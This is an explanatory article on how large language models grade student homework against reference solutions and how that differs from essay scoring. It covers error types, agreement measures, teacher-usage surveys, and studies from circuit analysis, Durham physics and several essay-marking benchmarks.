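# Using large language models to grade student homework: how it differs from essay and mathematics grading, and where reliability matters most

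## Homework graders, reference solutions and marks

Automated homework grading is the use of software to judge students' written answers. Schools and universities have had such software for decades, mostly for answers that are a choice, a number or a short phrase. Large language models have extended it to whole pages of working in the student's own words and notation. The software usually compares the student's work with a reference solution, a worked answer that the teacher has written or approved, and reports what is right, what is wrong and why. Most of the detailed evidence on how well this works comes from university science and engineering courses, where a problem often has one correct answer and several acceptable ways to reach it.

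A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model produces more text in reply. Recent models also accept images and files. A general-purpose model becomes a grader when someone writes a prompt that supplies the material and states how to judge it. Because the model's output normally involves some randomness, the same homework can receive a different mark on a second run.

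### What goes in and what comes out

A full grading request contains the problem, the reference solution, the rubric and the student's work. The rubric lists what earns or loses points, and how many. A criterion is a single item that the grader judges separately, such as the method or the units. The grader returns a mark, written feedback, or both.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, print the full prompt they used to assess homework from an undergraduate course at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which students calculate currents and voltages in electrical circuits. The prompt, about a page long, tells the model to act as an instructor and treat the official solution as always correct. The model must check whether the work is complete, whether the method is correct, whether the final answer is correct,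 whether there is an arithmetic error, and whether the units are clear and correct throughout. It should accept different variable names, rounding, and decimals in place of fractions, but it may not excuse a wrong number or sign as a typing slip. It should reply briefly if the work is correct and explain in detail if it is wrong. The prompt ends with the official solution and the student's solution, both in typed form.

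Chen and colleagues did not give their grader the problem statement or the circuit diagram, because the reference solution usually contained enough information. They asked it for feedback on five criteria but no points, and left any mark to somebody else.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, describe a fuller system that does award points. The software first breaks the instructor's rubric into small criteria, each with a maximum number of points and a list of common errors. The model then returns a score for every answer, along with the evidence for each criterion, feedback to the student and a statement of its confidence. The software rejects any score outside the permitted range. A second pass compares answers across the class and flags cases where similar reasoning earned different points. The instructor then approves, changes or rejects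 the result. Sapkota and Murshed tested only the grading step, and they propose the second pass and the instructor's review without testing them.

### Marks, feedback and what depends on them

The mark is the number of points awarded, and the feedback is the written explanation of what is right or wrong. One run of a model can produce both, but one can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a student may receive a fair 7 out of 10 with an explanation that blames the wrong line. According to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, feedback helps students learn, whereas grades represent achievement and often decide whether a student progresses. The article argues that a university that has approved a tool for drafting feedback should approve it again if an update lets the tool propose grades.

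In England and Wales, the ombudsman for student complaints cannot review academic judgement, which it defines as matters where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) points out that this protection for universities assumes an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, so a student can complain about it.

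How much a grading error costs depends on what the homework is for. Practice homework earns no credit, and its whole value lies in the feedback. Daka (2026), in *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, describes a platform at Imperial College London called Lambda Feedback, which responds to mathematical and technical problem sets the moment a student submits them. More than 1,000 students have used it. Mechanical Engineering adopted automated problem sets partly because its homework had previously received little or no feedback, so the alternative to an imperfect grader there was often silence. (The current version contains no language model, though its developers say a later one could.)

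In Imperial's Department of Computing, Robert Chatley has used language models on the weekly coding exercises of a compulsory second-year module with about 230 students. The exercises count towards the grade but carry only a small percentage of the module's credit. The model checks each submission against a detailed rubric and writes feedback, and a conventional program then calculates the mark from the model's output. Students received feedback within three working days.

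Examinations have the highest stakes, with more credit at risk and usually no second attempt. Sapkota and Murshed used a university examination in discrete mathematics with seven open-ended questions. Hall (2026), in *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, reports that Panagiotis Ipeirotis at New York University had a voice agent conduct oral final examinations for 36 students. Three language models graded the transcripts, as did the professor and a teaching assistant. Applying a result from one of these settings to another requires some argument, because an error rate that a teacher would accept in optional practice could be intolerable in a final.

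### Grading before language models

Early software could easily grade multiple-choice and numerical questions because programmers could list the acceptable answers in advance. For short written answers, some programs compared the student's text with the reference answer using hand-designed features: the number of shared words, scores for similarity of meaning, and grammatical relations between words. Others used a classifier, a program trained to sort the answers to one task. These methods could work when the reference answer was narrow. But if the reference answer is "the current halves because the resistance doubled", a student who writes "twice the ohms, so half the amps" is right despite sharing almost no vocabulary with it. Another who writes "the resistance halves because the current doubled" uses the same words but gets the physics backwards. Designers could add rules for such cases,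 but Chen and colleagues note that the features were specific to a discipline, and that the variety of students' solutions limited how well the systems performed and generalised. Sapkota and Murshed list the same weaknesses: valid alternative explanations, incomplete reasoning, and the move to a new instructor or course.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader that only marks answers "correct" or "incorrect" can make two kinds of error, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. For example, a problem might ask for the current when a 12-volt battery is connected to a 4-ohm resistor. The reference solution divides 12 by 4 and gives 3 amperes.

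One student writes 3 milliamperes instead of 3 amperes, and the grader passes the solution. Passing work that contains an error is a false acceptance. Another student first calculates the power, 36 watts, then divides it by 12 volts to get 3 amperes. This method is correct but longer, and the grader marks it wrong because it does not match the reference, which is a false rejection. A false acceptance leaves a misunderstanding in place, while a false rejection may create one. The grader can also report a mistake that the student did not make. This is an invented error, and it can occur even in work that is wrong for another reason.

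All these terms depend on somebody knowing the right verdict. In most studies, a teacher or teaching assistant's mark serves as the human reference mark, but human graders also miss things. Chatley compared the tool's output with human feedback on earlier years' submissions and reports that, where the two differed greatly, the tool was right "in most of the cases".

### Three measures of agreement

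When homework is marked on a points scale, counting right and wrong verdicts is too coarse, so researchers measure how close the grader's marks are to human marks. Here are five pieces of homework, each marked out of 5.

| Student | Human reference mark | Grader's mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. The gaps for the five students add up to 5 points, so the mean absolute error is 1.0 point.

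Rank correlation measures how closely the grader's ordering of the work by quality matches the human marker's. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Here the grader has swapped B and C and kept everyone else in place. The standard formula for marks without ties is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a student's two ranks and *n* is the number of students. This gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

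Quadratic weighted kappa squares each gap, so one large disagreement counts more than several small ones. It then compares the result with what chance would produce. The average squared gap in the table is 1.4. Assigning the grader's five marks to the five students at random would give an average of 5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.4/5, or 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

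The same five marks therefore give a rank correlation of 0.9 but a kappa of 0.72, because the grader marks a full point low on average, which lowers kappa but doesn't affect the ranking. Researchers don't all report the same measures. Sapkota and Murshed, for instance, report the Pearson correlation, which uses the marks themselves instead of their ranks (also 0.9 in this example), and exact agreement, the share of marks that are identical (one in five here). All of these measures compare only marks, so they don't assess the feedback.

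### How widely teachers use such graders

Teachers now commonly use AI, but most surveys find that few grade with it. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 American school teachers in April and May 2026. Of these, 62% had used AI in their work. Among those users, 15% (about 9% of all teachers polled) had used it for grading or written feedback, compared with 69% for study guides, quizzes and other classroom materials.

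International figures are older but similar. OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, which draws on a 2024 survey of teachers, found that about one in three had used AI, on average across OECD education systems. The OECD reports elsewhere that a quarter of these users assessed or marked work with it, which suggests about one teacher in twelve. The share among users varies widely between countries, and in Uzbekistan it was 85%. The survey's definition of AI also includes speech recognition and learning analytics, so not all of this marking involved a language model.

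England looks like an exception. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports on polls of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in November and December 2025. Of those who had used AI for schoolwork, 46% used it for marking. The article calls this use "more limited in depth" and concludes that most use of AI in schools is for other tasks, which seems inconsistent with a figure near half. The figure probably counts teachers who have ever tried AI for marking, and is weak evidence of how many rely on it.

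The gap between general use of AI and grading with it is even wider at universities. Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) found that 77% of faculty use AI in their teaching. But Watson and Rainie's *The AI Challenge* (2026) surveyed 1,057 American faculty in late 2025 and found that 2% used generative AI a lot to grade student work, 9% used it a little and 88% did not use it for grading. The sample was not scientific, and Watson and Rainie warn against generalising from it. The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada surveyed its own faculty in February and March 2026. Of the 288 who used generative AI for teaching, 7% graded with it and 18% drafted feedback with it, or roughly 4% and 11% of all respondents.

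Usage records help check what people tell pollsters. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 by users with higher-education email addresses, and Hall reports that 7% involved assessing student performance. Connecticut Public (2025) adds that educators who graded with Claude often delegated significant parts of the work to it, although the 22 faculty members surveyed alongside the analysis rated grading as the task it did least well. It is not known whether any of that output reached a student's record. The surveys also don't separate homework checked against a reference solution from essays, so the share of teachers using the kind of grader that Chen and colleagues tested could be much smaller than any of these percentages.

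The numbers may well rise. Across the OECD, 40% of teachers name too much marking as a source of stress, and companies that sell course-management software already advertise built-in AI grading, as Copeland (2026) observes in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*. In a report paid for by a vendor of assessment software, Hall also expects growth as these tools arrive.

Rules on AI grading have not kept up with its use. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* found in early 2026 that 58% of American public school teachers had no guidance of any kind on using AI for grading and feedback. Imperial encourages its staff to experiment and has no enforceable rule on when they may use AI in marking. In Australia, the University of Melbourne lets AI support the evaluation of students' work if staff review the output and remain responsible for the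 judgement. The University of Sydney forbids AI-driven marks in work that counts towards a grade, but permits approved tools for practice work and feedback. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to software that evaluates learning outcomes, with a limited exception for narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence the decision.

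## Grading by comparison with a reference solution

A grader with a reference solution must decide, for each criterion, whether the student's work earns the credit. The teacher wants to know whether the work is correct. Comparing it with the reference helps to judge this, but a match is much stronger evidence of correct work than a mismatch is of an error.

Most problems have several acceptable solutions, and the reference is one of them. A match with the reference is good evidence that a student's work deserves credit. Work that differs may be wrong, or it may be another acceptable solution that the teacher did not write down. A mismatch proves an error only if the problem has a single acceptable solution, and even a problem with one numerical answer usually allows several methods, notations and degrees of rounding.

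The grader therefore needs a reason beyond the mismatch to deduct marks, such as a step that does not follow from the one before, or a value that cannot be right if the reference is right. In the earlier battery example, the answer of 3 milliamperes contradicts the reference, while calculating the power first is only a different method.

A match also supports credit only for the part that matches. In the circuit homework that Chen and colleagues collected, one student got the final answers right with an equation that implicitly assumed an amplifier's output carries no current, which is false. A grader that compared only final answers would have passed the whole solution. (GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, noticed the faulty equation.)

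*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) roughly measures the asymmetry for factual questions. In its development tests, a language model judged 624 answers using only the reference answers. It passed 5 that it should have failed and failed 66 that it should have passed, mostly where the references were incomplete. These were factual answers without pages of working, so the proportions may not carry over to homework.

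### What the reference supplies

A reference solution supplies the correct final answer. Chen and colleagues put a short summary of it in the prompt alongside the full solution, because a model can easily compare two answers, and a wrong answer can lead it to look for the faulty step. The full solution adds the teacher's intended method, with intermediate values to compare with the student's. A model given only the correct current, 0.85 amperes, can tell that 1.61 is wrong. With the full solution, it can also look for the line where the student's equations stop agreeing with the reference.

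In circuit analysis, the reference solution also replaces the diagram. In one problem, students must find a certain current "in the circuit below", and the resistances, voltages and connections are all given in the drawing rather than the text. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe that drawing, it listed a resistor that did not exist and got several connections wrong. The grader could usually do without the drawing because the equations in the official solution include the component values as text.

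They also gave GPT-4o a typed solution to the same problem without a reference. They had changed the signs in two equations, which turned the correct answer of 0.85 amperes into 1.61, and they asked the model to find any arithmetic error. GPT-4o derived the first equation correctly, but then accepted the altered version and proposed 1.45 amperes as the corrected answer. This is one example from a 2024 model, but it shows why they gave the model the official solution instead of relying on its own calculations.

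### The circuit-analysis benchmark

The homework came from a course taught in autumn 2021. Chen and colleagues gathered 283 handwritten solutions by 37 students to 119 textbook problems, on six topics ranging from basic quantities such as voltage and power to how circuits respond to different frequencies. They used Mathpix, a commercial tool, to convert the students' work and the official solutions into LaTeX, a text format for typesetting equations, and then proofread the result by hand. The scores therefore don't measure how well the models can read handwriting.

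Each model received the prompt described earlier, which states that the official solution is always correct, and wrote feedback on the prompt's five criteria. Liangliang Chen, a former teaching assistant on the course, read the responses and rated the feedback on each criterion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of feedback that was fully correct.

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
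|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 48% | 89% | 93% |
| Method | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Final answer | 47% | 84% | 84% |
| Arithmetic | 35% | 83% | 78% |
| Units | 53% | 90% | 72% |
| Average | 52% | 89% | 85% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a baseline, GPT-4o was among the best commercial models of its time, and Llama 3 70B was a leading model that anyone could download. The table is now most useful for the differences between criteria, which are easy to misread.

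Llama 3 70B has the best scores for completeness and method, partly because it tended to approve solutions regardless of whether they were right. Most students finished their solutions and used a correct method, so a model that approved every solution would also have scored well on those two criteria. Students often left out units, and Llama 3 70B's score on that criterion fell to 72%. GPT-4o was stricter, which helped its score on units but also led it to criticise more correct work, including some answers that differed from the official one only in form. A score for a criterion therefore means little without knowing how many students got that criterion wrong.

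GPT-4o's average of 89% also understates how many students would have received a misleading assessment, because each solution gets five assessments. Across the 283 solutions, 162 of the 1,415 assessments were at least partly wrong. Given the results for each topic, the share of solutions with at least one faulty assessment could be anywhere from 18%, if the errors were concentrated in as few solutions as possible, to 56%, if they were spread as widely as possible. Chen and colleagues don't report the actual share.

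GPT-4o's performance also varied by topic, averaging 96% on basic circuit quantities but 78% on circuits with alternating sources, where students convert between waves, angles and complex numbers. The 78% is imprecise because it comes from only 29 solutions. One person rated all the feedback, so there is no way to know how often another instructor would have classed it differently.

In a follow-up, *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to correct GPT-4o's weaknesses. They split the single prompt into steps, each covering one aspect of the work, and combined arithmetic with the final answer. They also added brief descriptions of the circuit diagrams and hints aimed at the model's known mistakes. These prompting changes alone raised the rate of correct responses on entry-level topics from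 74.71% to 97.70%. But they wrote the hints after studying the model's errors on the same collection of homework, so a teacher using the method in a new course should probably expect a smaller gain.

### Marking with a right, a false and no solution

The circuit benchmark always supplied a correct reference, so it can't show how much the reference contributed. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) varied the reference in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. In their study at Durham University in England, they had models mark 771 questions from the university's examinations, 1,400 scientific plots and a set of short essays, where the results were very different. The experiment with references used another 1,151 questions whose solutions are public: 350 from GCSE papers, which pupils in England usually take at 16, 370 from A-level papers, usually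 taken at 18, and 431 from university textbooks. Most of the 1,151 were worth one or two marks.

GPT-3.5, rather than students, produced the mix of right and wrong answers to these questions. Yeadon and colleagues had used the model in earlier research. Three people from Durham marked each answer using the question and the reference answer, and the majority's mark became the human reference mark. All three agreed on 77% of answers.

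Five models from late 2025 then marked every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the right solution, and with a deliberately false one. To make the false solutions, the researchers had a model change the right answer in one of five mechanical ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or moving the decimal point by one place. The "committee" in the table is the mean of the five models' marks. The figures are mean absolute errors as a fraction of the marks available, so 0.1 is an error of one mark on a ten-mark question.

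| Marker | No solution | Right solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Providing the correct solution helped every model and cut the committee's error by about a third. Individual human markers had an error of 0.051 on the same scale, lower than that of any model in the table. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because each marker's own grade counted in the majority vote used as the standard.

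The improvement was also limited to faulty answers. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with the right one. A marker can't give more than full marks, so all of this error came from marks that were too low. The whole gain must have come from the other 499 answers, where the error must have fallen from about 0.19 to about 0.08.

The extreme cases fit this reading. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero. One was GPT-3.5's answer to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. It counted only the force of the water, about 4 million newtons, while the reference also included the air pressing down on the water, for a total of 28 million. The models accepted the smaller figure, which looks reasonable without the reference. With the right solution,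 the 13 cases fell to 2, while the number of answers to which all five models gave zero and the humans gave full marks rose from 9 to 12. The last two numbers are too small to prove that a reference causes false rejections, but they are no evidence that it prevents them.

Because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, their mistakes may differ from those of students, and Yeadon and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on performance in a real course. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real students. It tested LLM graders on the work of 570 students in a computer vision programming exam. Two human graders had already marked each student's work. With the reference solution, the cheapest Gemini model tested marked 1.78 points too low on average, out of 35. Without it, the same model marked 3.30 points too high, and its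 mean absolute error was about 0.8 points larger. Here too, supplying a reference lowered the marks. This improves accuracy when a grader would otherwise be too generous, but it could make a harsh grader less accurate.

### The argument for relying on a reference

Put formally, the case for trusting a grader that has a reference goes like this:

1. The reference solution is correct.
2. It contains what the grader needs to know to judge the work.
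3. The grader can tell a real conflict with the reference from a harmless difference.
4. Work that agrees with a correct and sufficient reference deserves credit, and work that really conflicts with it does not.
5. So the grader's marks will be reliable.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The fourth is nearly true by definition, but the others depend on the course. Researchers can make sure the reference is correct before an experiment, but in an ordinary course it might contain a typo or belong to last year's version of the problem, with different numbers. Software can also introduce errors. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns the lecturer's handwritten solution into a text summary, and the grader sees only the summary. If the model misread a digit, the error would affect every student who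 answered the question.

### A wrong reference

The false solutions at Durham test the first premise. Every model graded much less accurately with a false solution than with no solution, and the committee's error was two and a half times as large. Many correct answers lost nearly all their marks, with a pronounced cluster of errors between 0.8 and 1.0 of the marks available. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to work that human graders had marked as fully correct.

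The models evidently had some of the knowledge needed to mark better, because they marked the same answers fairly well without a solution. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that models defer to the reference instead of checking the physics independently. That seems to describe what happened accurately, but the prompt encouraged it. It told the models to mark by comparing the response with the solution and to be strict about what earned credit, and it didn't ask them to question the solution. The experiment also had no human markers working from false solutions, so it can't show whether people under the same instructions would have caught the errors.

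The false solution reduced rank-order agreement less than it reduced accuracy. The committee's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.85 with no solution, 0.89 with the right one and 0.77 with the false one. A teacher who looked only at rankings could therefore miss a faulty reference that was causing students to lose most of their marks.

More reasoning did not reliably protect against false solutions. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step before giving a mark, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253, still well above its error with no solution. A related DeepSeek model that reasons by default had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than the original. The researchers tentatively suggest that this model may have used its extra reasoning on the comparison with the reference.

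*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem, in which models ignored the reference. The study replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones and asked models to judge answers strictly by the reference supplied, so an answer matching the wrong reference counted as correct. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy by this standard dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because they conflicted with what it had learned in training. When the wrong reference was plausible, accuracy dropped less, to 77.1%.

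Two differences between the studies help reconcile their findings. The false solutions at Durham were small alterations of the right answer, so they were more like the plausible references in the tests by Lee and colleagues than the random ones. The Durham models were also newer, and in Lee and colleagues' tests the newer and reasoning models followed the reference more closely. GPT-5 followed the wrong reference almost every time, with 95.3% accuracy on science questions even when the reference was random. A version of the open model Qwen 3 that reasons before answering scored 85.2% on the same test, against 49.3% for the version that does not. However, these questions had short factual answers and involved no working.

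A teacher wants the model to follow the reference when the reference is right and the model is mistaken, for example about a sign convention peculiar to the course. Following the reference is harmful when it is wrong, and a model that has only the reference and its own answer can't always tell which is correct. A sensible precaution would be to have a model solve each problem without the reference before marking begins, and to have the teacher check every disagreement. None of these experiments tested that procedure, but correcting a reference at that stage would fix the marks of the whole class.

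### Incomplete and overly specific references

A reference can be correct and still leave out something the grader needs. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* includes 26 answers that people judged factually correct although they did not match the reference. Models that had only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models also had relevant retrieved facts, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. For homework, those facts might be the problem statement, a description of the diagram, or a note of what the course allows students to assume.

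Gaps in the reference solution can also lead models to award marks they shouldn't. One of the two Durham answers that still received full marks from every model, even with the right solution, was about comparing a hot water bottle and a heated seed pack fairly. The solution gave examples of acceptable suggestions but did not say how precise a student had to be, and the models accepted a vague suggestion that the human markers had rejected. A longer worked solution might not have prevented this, because the models lacked the standard for awarding the mark, which belongs in a rubric.

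An overly specific reference is complete but shows only one of several acceptable solutions. Grading with it depends most on the third premise, that the grader can tell an answer that contradicts the reference from one that merely differs from it. The prompt at Durham told the models to credit a correct alternative method, but the reference still did not reduce their error on fully correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the reference may have acted as a stricter template, leading the models to reject valid wording. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) also reports that models have difficulty grading consistently when a student's reasoning differs from the standard approach.

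A grader may sometimes do better without a reference. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model designed for programming, marked the computer vision examination more than 7 points too low on average. Its error fell when Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution, which suggests that it had been penalising code for looking different from the reference. On a second examination, in machine learning, the same change made almost no difference. Teachers therefore can't assume that a reference will affect a model's grading in the same way in every course.

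A less drastic remedy is to supply more references. *RefGrader* (2025) describes a system that grades proofs from mathematics competitions using a collection of correct solutions to each problem. The software groups the solutions by approach, finds the group most similar to the student's proof, and grades the proof against that group. Adding a similar reference improved most measures of grading quality, even when the system did not write a rubric. A course that repeats its problems could build such a collection from earlier students' correct solutions. The collection would not help the first student to use a new approach, whose work the grader would have to check step by step.

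## Why essay scoring is a different task

Essay questions rarely have a reference solution that a grader can compare the work with. If a physics student is asked to discuss in 300 words whether Karl Popper or Thomas Kuhn gave the better account of how science works, either answer can earn a high mark, and two excellent essays may share hardly any content. The grader has to judge the essay's overall quality and place it on a scale, using a rubric that describes each level in words.

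Essay criteria leave room for disagreement. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Estonia, where assessors must decide whether a title is "captivating" and whether the vocabulary is "rich and unique". Two experienced assessors can disagree about a title without either having made a mistake. In circuit homework, graders can settle a disagreement about the current by recalculating it. No calculation can show whether a title is captivating, so researchers testing an essay grader can only compare it with human marks, however much the markers disagree.

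### The Durham essays

Yeadon and colleagues also tested the five models from their false-solution experiment on short physics essays. The essays came from an earlier Durham study, *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), which compared 150 essays that students had submitted before ChatGPT existed with 150 written by GPT-4. Five markers who did not know which essays were GPT-4's gave the two groups similar marks. The 300 essays made up 60 scripts of five essays each. Yeadon and colleagues used five scripts as examples and the other 55 for the test.

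The human markers all had experience of the course. Any two of them differed by 6.8 marks out of 100 on average, but the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, so one marker's ordering of the scripts was almost useless for predicting another's. Both figures are possible because most marks were in or near the 60s, and markers who use such a narrow range can't be far apart even if they disagree completely about which scripts are better.

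The models marked the essays in three ways. In the first, they had only the question and the essay. In the second, they also had the human markers' guidance, which lists course content and ideas that an essay might include. The third added the five example scripts, chosen to range from near the bottom of the class to near the top, with their average human marks.

| Marking | Average mark | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
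|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The standard deviation measures how spread out the marks are. For the human markers, the last two columns compare one marker with another. For the models, those columns compare the five-model committee with the average of the five human markers.

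Without examples, the models were about 13 or 14 marks too harsh. The guidance hardly changed this, and it raised the error of one model, Grok 4.1, from 9.6 to 14.5 marks. The examples brought the average mark close to the human average and cut the committee's error to less than half the usual gap between two human markers. But they did not improve how the models ranked the scripts. The rank correlation stayed near zero for every model in all three conditions, and no result was distinguishable from zero.

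### The right marks in the wrong order

Yeadon and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks out of 20, and a grader gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and spread are exactly right, but the order is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. A department that compared only the distribution of marks with last year's would not notice the error.

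Mean absolute error would reveal this grader's errors, since the gaps of 8, 4, 0, 4 and 8 average 4.8 marks out of 20. It is much less useful when the marks are close together. If the essays deserve 64, 65, 66, 67 and 68 out of 100, a grader that reverses their order has an average error of only 2.4 marks.

The Durham scripts were close to this second case. In the prompt that Yeadon and colleagues print, the average human marks for the five examples run from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20 (61 to 71 out of 100), roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the other scripts had a similar spread, a marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would have been wrong by two or three marks on average, about the same as the committee when it was given examples. The examples showed the models where marks usually fall, and that alone is enough to make the error small.

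### A failing of the models or of the benchmark

No grader can agree closely with human markers who don't agree with one another. We can use test theory to estimate the highest correlation a grader could have reached. If *k* markers correlate with one another at *r* on average, the reliability of their average mark is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For five markers and a correlation of 0.054, this gives 0.22. A grader that perfectly judged whatever quality all five markers were responding to would correlate with their average mark at about the square root of that, or 0.47.

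The committee's correlation without guidance was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.34. This is below the estimated best possible result of 0.47, which suggests that the models missed some of what the markers agreed on. But the figure of 0.054 is very uncertain, with an interval of −0.21 to 0.31, so the best possible result could have been anywhere from zero to about 0.8. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the models judge essays. Yeadon and colleagues likewise warn against taking their results as proof that language models are inherently poor at it. They think that these essays were poorly suited to ranking anybody.

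When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the scripts repeatedly, its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.85, so it was evidently responding to something in the essays, though its marks for a single script could vary by as much as 15. Authorship may be part of the explanation, because the models tended to give GPT-4's essays lower marks than the students', while the human averages for the two groups were 66.4 and 66.2. The marks alone can't show whether the models were biased against GPT-4's style or detected a real weakness that people missed.

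Any marker can see whether a scientific plot has the right axes, labels and units. On 1,400 such plots, the three models that could read images had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human marks.

### Essays on which people agree more

If the Durham benchmark was the main problem, models should do better where human markers agree. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested this on 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6. The human markers agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.745. The 18 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had a median rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, far above any correlation on the Durham essays. The best had a kappa of 0.604, short of the 0.70 that testing organisations usually require. Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.748 on a subset of 50 essays, level with the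 human markers, although with so few essays the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

The open-weight models also avoided the ends of the scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the human markers, and essays that people had scored 6 received an average of 4.0. Rangel and Davalos's conclusion that the models' main weakness is how they use the scale seems only partly right. When the researchers used 100 human-scored essays to convert the average score of the three best models to the human scale, kappa reached only 0.621. It rose to 0.758 when they added essay length to the formula.

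Length is also a reason to be careful with the human scores. Their correlation with word count was 0.73, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models' scores. A formula that used only word count, fitted to 100 human scores, had a kappa of 0.688, higher than every open-weight model. Longer essays may well be better, since they have more room to develop an argument. But the markers may also have agreed partly because they all favoured long essays, in which case a model that judged the content more fairly could agree with them less.

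In Estonia, two assessors mark each school-leaving essay. In the upper secondary examination, a third assessor steps in if their marks differ by more than 30%, which happened for 8.5% of 7,672 essays in 2024. Karjus and colleagues used essays from that year's trial examinations, 781 from the 9th grade and 764 from the 12th. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 to score nine criteria separately, worth up to 27 points in total. The mean absolute error ranged from 2.7 to 4.2 points in the 9th grade and from 3.4 to 5.0 in the 12th. Much of this error came from marking too leniently or too harshly overall. GPT-4.1, for example, gave the 12th-grade essays 4.7 points too many on average.

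Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the total scores in the 9th grade and 36% to 55% in the 12th were within the human score range, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the models were "always staying within the human score range". The range is also generous, because Karjus and colleagues calculated its bottom by adding up the lower mark on each criterion and its top by adding up the higher mark. They don't report rank correlations, so it is unknown whether the models put the essays in the right order.

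Results for university essays are more mixed. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. The rank correlation with the official marks ranged from 0.34 to 0.67, depending on the model and the university. Earlier studies of pairs of human markers on comparable work found 0.47 to 0.93, so the best result, at Cambridge, was within the human range and those at Manchester Metropolitan were below it. The models again gave marks that were too close together. Where human marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks typically differed by 2.5 to 3. Explicitly telling the models to avoid this did not improve any model's accuracy. Averaging the three models' marks did not help either, because the models tended to make the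 same errors.

The study from Cardiff found the most severe crowding. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. The models marked each essay on seven criteria, first with the rubric alone and later with human marks, or human marks and comments, as a guide. Their average overall mark was between 3.6 below and 7.3 above the human average of 66.1, depending on the model and the prompt. For individual essays, the difference ranged from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above it. The researchers' statistical model predicted that the language models would give about 66 to an essay the human marker gave 50, and about 67 to one the human marker gave 80. Adding human marks and comments improved the results only modestly and inconsistently.

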